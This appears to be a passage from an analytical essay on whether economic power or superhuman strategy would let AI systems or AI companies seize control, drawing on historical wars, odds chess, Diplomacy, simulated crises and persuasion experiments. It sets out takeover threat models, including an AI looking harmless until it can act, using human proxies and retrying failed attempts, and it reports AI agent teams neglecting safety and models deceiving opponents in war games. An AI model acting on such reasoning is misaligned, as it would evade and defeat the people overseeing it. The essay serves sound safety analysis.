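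To escape this dependence, a company would need physical power of its own. Davidson estimates that the world's productive buildings and machines are worth about 400 trillion dollars. If a company bought 1 trillion dollars' worth, and its machines could double their own number every month, it would have 512 trillion dollars' worth after nine months. Davidson first expected each doubling to take about a year, but now thinks faster growth is more plausible. Even with monthly doublings, the government would have nine months to notice a private company building more industry than the rest of the world combined.

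An AI system with aims of its own would lose the most at this step, since it would legally own nothing. It would need people to hold property on its behalf, or owners who kept approving its payments without understanding them. This obstacle would mostly disappear if machines also did the policing.

### Forces that do not desert

Armies often lose effectiveness because soldiers have interests of their own. Rulers sabotage their armies for fear of coups, and soldiers desert governments that have persecuted their families. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove both problems. A dictator could let them train realistically and put them under the best commander, because that commander could not turn them against the dictator. The Afghan government also suffered from high turnover, with soldiers going home after three years. Machines would avoid this problem, since a trained model can be kept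 and copied.

However, machines may not obey reliably. Identical machines may all share a single loyalty, unlike the people in an army. Suppose each of 100 human-led units has a 1 per cent chance of joining a revolt, independently of the others. The chance that more than half do so is practically zero. But if all 100 units run the same software, and it has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault or hidden instruction that makes them change sides, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all do so at once.

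This danger would be worst for someone using AI to seize power. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotter would have to trust the AI completely and could not easily use people to keep it in check. The coup could therefore leave AI systems in control instead of the plotter. Human rulers would lose less power to disloyal officers, but they could lose it to AI systems instead.

### Coordination among AI agents

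An AI that ran an economy would be a very large group of agents working together, and a group can behave badly even if each agent in it behaves well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. One agent in the team managed the project, and the other eight each wrote part of the program.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To catch 95 per cent of them, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients at 4,000 dollars each and discharge the other 73 at 500 dollars each, an average of 1,445 dollars. No program could meet both goals, so the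 agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

The teams gave up more lives than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies would behave, and more capable models did not reliably do better.

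Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program. They tested the whole thing less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage across models fell from 24 percentage points to 4. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and to have the manager write down what safety required.

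The teams that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money because the two goals conflicted by design, so the study does not show that AI teams are incompetent. The tasks came from earlier work by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues (2026), who concluded that AI organisations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents. Human owners would bear most of the loss, since their AI workforce might pursue whatever goal was easy to divide up and neglect the one that no agent was responsible for. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of drift better than it fits a planned takeover.

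AI systems trying to gain control would also need to coordinate, and the same failing might hold them back. But the remedy in the study took only a few paragraphs of instructions, while South Vietnam and Afghanistan could not fix their armies in a decade. The largest team in the study had 12 agents, so it is weak evidence of how millions would coordinate.

### Casualties and public support

In Mack's theory, casualties and taxes divide a strong state at home until it gives up. Robots have no families to protest their loss, so a state with AI forces would probably lose less of its advantage to these divisions. But the change may be smaller than it looks, because French critics of the Algerian War objected mainly to its cost and the army's conduct, and using robots would not have resolved either complaint. A government that could fight without losing soldiers might also start more wars over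 things it cared little about.

An AI with its own aims would not have to win elections. But the people resisting it would be fighting for their survival, which Mack thought made weak sides so hard to defeat.

### Does the dominant side still need people?

Most of the evidence that strong states lose comes from wars with coercive aims, where they needed people's cooperation, as France did in Algeria and the United States in Afghanistan. Even Cortés, the best known of Kokotajlo's precedents for an AI takeover, needed tens of thousands of local allies.

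An actor that could replace human workers, officials and soldiers would not need people's cooperation. It would only need to keep them from stopping it, which it could do by force. Whether economic dominance gives control therefore depends on what the dominant side still needs from people and what would happen if they refused to provide it.

Some historical winners wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. The Mapuche had kept their independence from Spain for centuries, but Chile and Argentina wanted their territory for farms and ranches and had conquered it by the mid-1880s, using rifles, railways and the telegraph. From 1835 to 1842, the US Army fought to remove the Seminoles from Florida, and it stopped when only a few hundred were left in the swamps. The resistance was costly to the Americans, but they got nearly all the land they wanted. These cases are more worrying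 precedents than Vietnam or Algeria, because the weaker side could not win by withholding its labour or its loyalty.

People's share of output is a poor measure of whether they still have that kind of leverage. Suppose AI did 95 per cent of all work by value, and people did the other 5 per cent by repairing power lines, running chip factories and unloading ships. If those people stopped, most of the AI's work would soon stop too, much as the Afghan government's Black Hawks stopped flying once the foreign contractors left. People could therefore keep considerable leverage long after AI dominated the economy, then lose most of it fairly quickly once robots could do the remaining essential jobs.

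That leverage depends on people acting together. The East India Company needed the cooperation of enough soldiers, clerks and bankers, not of most Indians, and got it by paying regularly. An AI company or AI system with most of the world's income could afford to pay a small number of essential workers extremely well, so it would still need people to comply, but securing their compliance would be much cheaper.

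Armies also need local knowledge, and they have often failed against guerrillas because they could not tell them from civilians. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance larger in scale and more accurate, which would help any ruler with access to phones and cameras. In Xinjiang, from 2016 onwards, the Chinese government combined such tools with thousands of new police posts and with officials who stayed in people's homes. AI might do much of that work without the officials. People could still hide by giving up their phones and meeting in person, but they would find it harder to organise and might have to leave the cities. AI would probably do most to make up for a ruler's lack of local knowledge where life was already digital.

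### What a thousandfold lead is worth

The contest success function, which turns a ratio of resources into a chance of winning, can show why it matters so much what caused strong sides to lose in the past. Strong sides have won about 70 per cent of very unequal wars. The table assumes a typical lead of 10 to 1 in those wars and compares three explanations that each produce that win rate.

| Why the strong side wins only 70% of the time at 10 to 1 | At 100 to 1 | At 1,000 to 1 |
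|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot (m = 0.37) | 85% | 93% |
| The strong side wastes resources (m = 1, each unit 23% as effective) | 96% | 99.6% |
| People refuse to cooperate after 23% of victories (m = 1) | 76% | 77% |

A thousandfold lead still leaves a 7 per cent chance of losing if luck explains the defeats, but it is nearly always enough if waste explains them. In the last row, extra wealth hardly helps, because the strong side already wins almost all the fighting and can still fail to get what it fought for. But if an AI could do without people's cooperation, its chance in that row would rise from 77 to 99.9 per cent, a far bigger gain than it would get from a hundred times more wealth.

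Very few wars have been so unequal, so past wars cannot show which explanation is right at such ratios. The answer is probably a mixture. Relying on past wars could also overstate or understate how much control economic dominance would give AI.

Past wars may make control look too easy. Most winners fought one opponent over a limited aim, while controlling the world would require winning repeatedly. With a 93 per cent chance of winning each contest, an AI would have only a 48 per cent chance of winning ten independent contests in a row. Countries that feared total domination would also have more reason to unite than the neighbours of an ordinary conqueror.

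Historical cases may also make control look too hard. Each victory would add resources for the next contest, so the contests would not be independent. Strong states usually committed a small part of their wealth and could withdraw when they lost, whereas an AI system that expected people to shut it down would have no reason to hold back. If it survived a failed attempt, it could try again. With a 20 per cent chance each time, five attempts would give it a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The weaker sides in past wars also had foreign help. Pakistan backed the Taliban, and China and the Soviet Union backed North Vietnam, but people would have no foreign backer if AI dominated every large economy.

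### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies are still far from dominating the economy, but they already have a lot of money and are spending it to influence politics. Their main tool in the American elections of November 2026 was the super PAC, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. The groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z wanted to block state laws on AI and punish the politicians who promoted them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). By late October, these groups were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

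Most of the Republicans the AI groups backed lost, and so did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Texas Governor Greg Abbott took more than $9 million from donors connected to data centres and lost his bid for a fourth term, according to Gault (2026) in *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers*.

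This is weaker evidence against the power of money than it seems. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local contests. The industry was also outspent. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $27.9 million from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds. Three sets of donors had given the main pro-industry network $75 million, so it had apparently kept much of its money in reserve. An analyst comparing the two sides' total wealth would have expected the industry to far outspend its opponents.

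The AI industry's political money also went to different sides. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, traced the spending to divisions within the industry. Anthropic, for example, had given 20 million dollars to a group that favours regulation. Rich companies with different aims can cancel out each other's influence, which is another reason not to treat "AI" as a single actor.

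The votes on data centres are clearer, because the ballot question was about the industry itself. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and Gage reports that 40 went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against data centres in an advisory referendum, according to Miller's *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, so they could oppose data centres without believing anything about AI taking control.

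Towns could say no because they control land and permits that the companies need. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a company does not need every town to agree, and can look for willing ones in other states or abroad. Elon Musk, who builds rockets and AI, said after the results that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

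## Would superhuman strategic skill remove the losses?

Many defeats of strong states look like the result of incompetence. Russia sent too few infantry to Kyiv and told many of its soldiers only hours beforehand that they were going to war. When China fought Japan in 1894, its southern fleets largely stayed out. A far more competent strategist would not have made these mistakes, so past defeats may be a poor guide to what an AI could do with the same resources.

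Baldwin objected that no defeat can disprove an explanation based on a lack of skill. A fair test has to separate the losses that skill can prevent from those it can't. It also needs contests where skill was measured independently of the result, such as games between players with known ratings.

### Which losses depend on skill?

| Source of the loss | Example | What a far better strategist could do |
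|---|---|---|
| Avoidable errors | Russian columns kept driving into minefields near Vuhledar | Avoid most of them, if people follow the orders |
| An opponent who adapts | The Boers turned to guerrilla war after losing Bloemfontein | Anticipate some responses and react faster |
| The aim itself | France needed Algerians to accept its rule | Choose a cheaper aim, or find a way to do without consent |
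| Physical delays | NATO countries had closed most of their shell production lines | Start earlier and waste less time |
| Unpredictable events | Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor after eighty days | Keep reserves and avoid plans that need luck |

Skill should help most with errors, but leaders made some famous errors even though they or their advisers foresaw the danger. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Johnson that nobody could promise victory in Vietnam, however many American troops went there. Johnson sent more troops anyway. Rulers who coup-proof their armies often know that they are weakening them. A brilliant adviser would have told these leaders what they already knew or had heard, so skill prevents such losses only if the strategist makes the decisions or can persuade the person who does.

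Against an opponent who adapts, strategic skill helps only as far as it exceeds the opponent's. If both sides have equally good AI, neither gains an advantage.

When the losses depend on the aim, a good strategist would often decline the war, which would improve its record but give it no more control. An American government that had made a deal with the Taliban in 2001 might have avoided a twenty-year war, but it would not have got the democratic Afghanistan it later fought for. The more worrying possibility is that a clever enough strategist would find a way to control a population without its consent.

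Physical delays limit what faster thinking can achieve. Suppose a weapons programme needs 12 months of decisions followed by 36 months of building and testing. If an AI makes every decision instantly, the programme still takes 36 months, which is only a quarter less than the original 48. A better design might also shorten the building and testing, but someone would first have to find out whether it worked.

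### Friction and the doubts about strategy

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He compared a commander to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. An army has more friction than a machine because it consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay.

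A rough calculation shows how far skill could reduce friction. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must work, and each has a 97 per cent chance of working. The plan then has a 54 per cent chance of success (0.97²⁰). If a perfect strategist makes 15 of the steps certain but can do nothing about the other five, the chance rises to 86 per cent. An ordinary general could get the same chance from a plan with only five such steps.

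Some scholars doubt that strategy works at all. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), defined it as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and answered ten criticisms of the idea. They differ a good deal in how much a better mind would help:

- Some concern the strategist's own mind. Leaders misunderstand their own motives, and nobody can keep track of every link between a military action and its political effects. An AI might do much better here, though it could have biases of its own.
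- Others concern luck and complexity. Observers call a gamble brilliant because it succeeded, and small accidents can upset any plan.
- Coercion has a problem of its own, because the enemy may not understand a threat as its sender meant it.
- The rest concern organisations and politics. Armies follow their own routines, and democracies change course or settle on compromises that make no military sense.

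Betts accepts much of this, but not the conclusion that strategy is impossible. On luck, he argues that we should judge a decision by the odds at the time. Churchill's choice to fight on in 1940 rested partly on false hopes about how Britain could win, yet a poor chance of victory could still be better than submitting to Hitler. On complexity, he replies that if nobody could predict anything about war, there would be no reason to prefer any policy, including peace, to another. Enough military plans roughly succeed to make planning worthwhile. Still, he thinks any particular strategy has weak prospects, and he prefers simple plans that leave room for things to go wrong.

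His answers suggest that superhuman skill would be useful but would not make elaborate schemes safe. He also assumes that armies and governments are made up of people. Machines would remove some of that friction, but not breakdowns, bad weather or enemy fire.

### Does long-range planning reward superhuman skill?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed "strategizing" among the superpowers an AI might develop. He meant planning, forecasting and setting priorities well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing a fight against a superintelligence to a chess game against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They also argue that people understand the real world's rules much less well than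 those of chess, so a smarter opponent could win by a method its victims did not know existed.

By contrast, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra skill helps less as plans get longer, because so many people and accidents affect the result. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields and may even make plans lasting years. In their view, an AI engineer would be much better than a human one, but an AI chief executive might be little better than a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They conclude that an AI trying to take over would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, and would probably have no decisive advantage in strategy.

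Chaotic systems show why returns to better forecasting might diminish. Suppose errors in a forecast double every month. A forecaster who starts with errors a thousand times smaller can predict only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten months.

But a strategist does not have to see the whole future. A sailor who adjusts course every day can cross an ocean without knowing next month's weather. An AI that noticed changes sooner and corrected its plans more often could build up a large advantage without accurate long-range forecasts. The diminishing returns apply less to plans people can revise than to plans they must fix in advance. They still matter for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a war.

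AI has been catching up with the best human forecasters on questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and language models estimate the probability of future events. The score is the average squared error, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model. It projected from the trend that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

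These results weaken any claim that people have a special gift for judging political events. They bear less on Barak and Edelman's main point, because most of the questions resolve within months. In Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgment, accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years ahead. An AI could beat every superforecaster on next month's events and still know little about how people in an occupied country will feel about their government in ten years.

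Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders is weaker. They cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, in which those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But the heads of small companies scored only about 0.4 above average in the same data, so scores rise with company size. Boards also choose executives for connections, ambition and experience, and we cannot infer from differences between Swedish men what a mind far outside the human range would do.

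Later developments have also weakened two of the essay's other premises. The essay said that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Since 2024, developers have used it to produce large gains in mathematics and programming, and systems trained this way can work on one problem for hours. But hours are still far short of the years-long plans in the essay, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. War offers few such checks, and nobody can restart a war to try a different move.

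The other premise is that people with AI advisers would keep pace with AI acting alone. Barak and Edelman mention a counterexample from chess in a footnote. A person and a chess engine together used to beat an engine alone, but the person probably adds nothing now. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. A government may still want people to have a veto, but the veto could make decisions worse or slower.

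### Chess with missing pieces

Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, directly tests whether skill can make up for a lack of resources. In November 2025, 19 players at a Jerusalem chess club played slow games for cash prizes against versions of the engine Leela trained for odds chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in the 31 games Leela started without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on one graphics card in a home computer.

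With a draw counted as half a point, Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent. The Elo system, which rates chess players, converts a score s into a difference in rating:

Difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook played like a 2321-rated human with a full set of pieces, roughly the level of a low-ranking master. Its true level may be higher, because many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. The report estimates that a player rated about 2400 would have an even chance against it. Top engines are too strong to rate precisely against people, but if Leela's normal rating is about 3500, playing without a rook lowers it by roughly 1,200 points.

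A full army is worth 39 points by the usual piece values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). These values give a rough ratio of material for each handicap. The results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, come from Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Human's material advantage | Speed | Result |
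|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | 1.08 to 1 | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 1.15 to 1 | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | Queen | 1.3 to 1 | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match |
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 1.15 to 1 | Slow | Leela won 22–9 |

These ratios are much smaller than the 10-to-1 advantages common in asymmetric wars, but material matters far more in chess. Suppose a master who is a rook ahead, a ratio of 1.15 to 1, would score 99 per cent against an equally good master. To match that result, the formula that turns a ratio of resources into a chance of winning needs an m of about 33. The illustrations for war used values between 0.37 and 3.

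The worked example therefore gives two very different measures of Leela's skill. In material, its skill overcame an advantage of only 15 per cent. But it also turned odds of 99 to 1 against it into odds of 2.4 to 1 in its favour, an improvement of about 240 times. If m were 1 in war, an equal improvement would cancel out a 240-fold advantage in resources. The chess results show that skill can reverse an advantage that would nearly always decide a game between equals, but they don't show which measure applies to war.

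More thinking time helps the weaker player a great deal. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela started without a rook and performed at a rating of about 2909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem. Another grandmaster, Liang, won one game, drew seven and lost six when Leela gave up a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten fastest games.

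*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that only one player won the challenge in which the chess engine Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster and one of the strongest blitz players who tried, won 20–14 despite losing more games than he won on the first day. He credited his practice in very fast games against another Leela bot. People can adapt to a stronger opponent if they survive long enough to learn from it, but in war they may not.

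Leela also had unusually good information about its opponents' weaknesses. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* explains that ordinary engines play too cautiously when giving odds because they assume perfect replies. The queen-odds bot trained against a model of strong human players, so it learned which positions people get wrong. An AI strategist could study history in the same way, but it would have only a few hundred wars to learn from, most of them fought with obsolete weapons, while people have played more than a million games against the Leela bots alone.

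Skill also depends on having resources to use. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. After some pieces were traded, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. Online results at large handicaps may also overstate the engine's strength, because people who keep winning tend to move on to a harder setting, and many players match its fast pace and blunder.

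### Why a war is not a chess game

The human players in these matches could not use an engine. With an extra rook and Stockfish choosing their moves, they would have won almost every game against Leela. This supports Barak and Edelman, because a country facing a hostile AI could use AI too. But that country's AI would have to be trustworthy and nearly as strong as the hostile one, and it might be neither if the government depended on models from the same company that made the hostile AI.

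Chess players can see the whole board, while commanders often don't know where the enemy is or what it wants. AI can still beat people when information is hidden. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without seeing their cards. But poker has fixed rules, and a program can practise it against itself millions of times. In war, the strategist may not even know which actions are possible.

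Unclear rules could favour either side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the smarter side to discover new moves, as the Spaniards had weapons that no Aztec could have planned for. But an unfamiliar method usually needs testing. Europeans had used and improved the Spaniards' weapons for generations, while an AI that designed a new weapon in secret might have only one chance to find out whether it worked.

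Political opponents, unlike chess players, can sometimes do best by refusing to play, as when guerrillas avoid battle or a government disconnects a data centre. Refusing works only if people recognise the threat and agree to act, so an AI would have a strong incentive to look harmless for as long as it could. Victory also may not settle a conflict the way checkmate ends a chess game, because the conqueror may still have to get the losing side to accept its rule.

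### Diplomacy and simulated crises

The board game *Diplomacy*, set in Europe before the First World War, is closer to politics than chess is. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Cicero scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

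An equal share for seven players would be about 14 per cent, so Cicero got less than twice that. Cicero was strong but not superhuman, and the game also limits what skill can achieve, because the other players can unite against a leader. Anonymity probably helped Cicero, since its opponents did not know that one player was a machine.

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later ran 24 more games to find out why Cicero won. It consistently outplayed people by making better moves, but it was worse than they were at deception and persuasion. This is evidence that tactical skill can win even in a game built around negotiation. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which write far more convincingly than Cicero did.

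Simulated crises provide evidence about how language models behave under pressure, but not about whether they would win. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes in the instructions altered their choices. There was no way to judge whether the experts or the models played better, because nobody knows which decisions would have led to the best result.

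Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played one another. The models reasoned carefully about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes deliberately misled them. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender. Accidents made an action more severe than the model had intended in 86 per cent of the games.

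A simulated nuclear strike kills nobody, so these models may have taken more risks than they would in a real crisis. The accident rate also depended on the rules Payne wrote. But the games illustrate a limit on the competence argument, because two skilled strategists can both reason well and still end up in a war neither wanted.

### Persuasion

Many strong states have failed because they couldn't get other people's cooperation, so persuasion may be the most valuable skill an AI strategist could have. Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive, pointing out that being cleverer than a dog is little help in getting it to give up a bone.

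Later experiments contradict them where people agree to talk. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the opinion studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. In a separate study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

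The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters and made the AI write short messages at human speed, the two sides tied. The AI could supply more facts in the same time, but it had apparently not found arguments that nobody else could think of. Its advantage would shrink in a spoken conversation or with a busy official who reads only one page.

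Persuasion also requires a willing audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

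| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every group's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so brief remarks must also have been less persuasive than a full argument.

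The result is reassuring about secret attempts to change a whole country's opinions, at least over two months and on one policy. A company that wanted a large effect would have to argue openly, where users and regulators could see it. But a strategist may need to convince only a few people who have already asked for its advice. When George Ball tried to keep Johnson out of a larger war in Vietnam, he had to change one man's mind in open discussion. Of the settings in these experiments, AI did best in the one most like Ball's.
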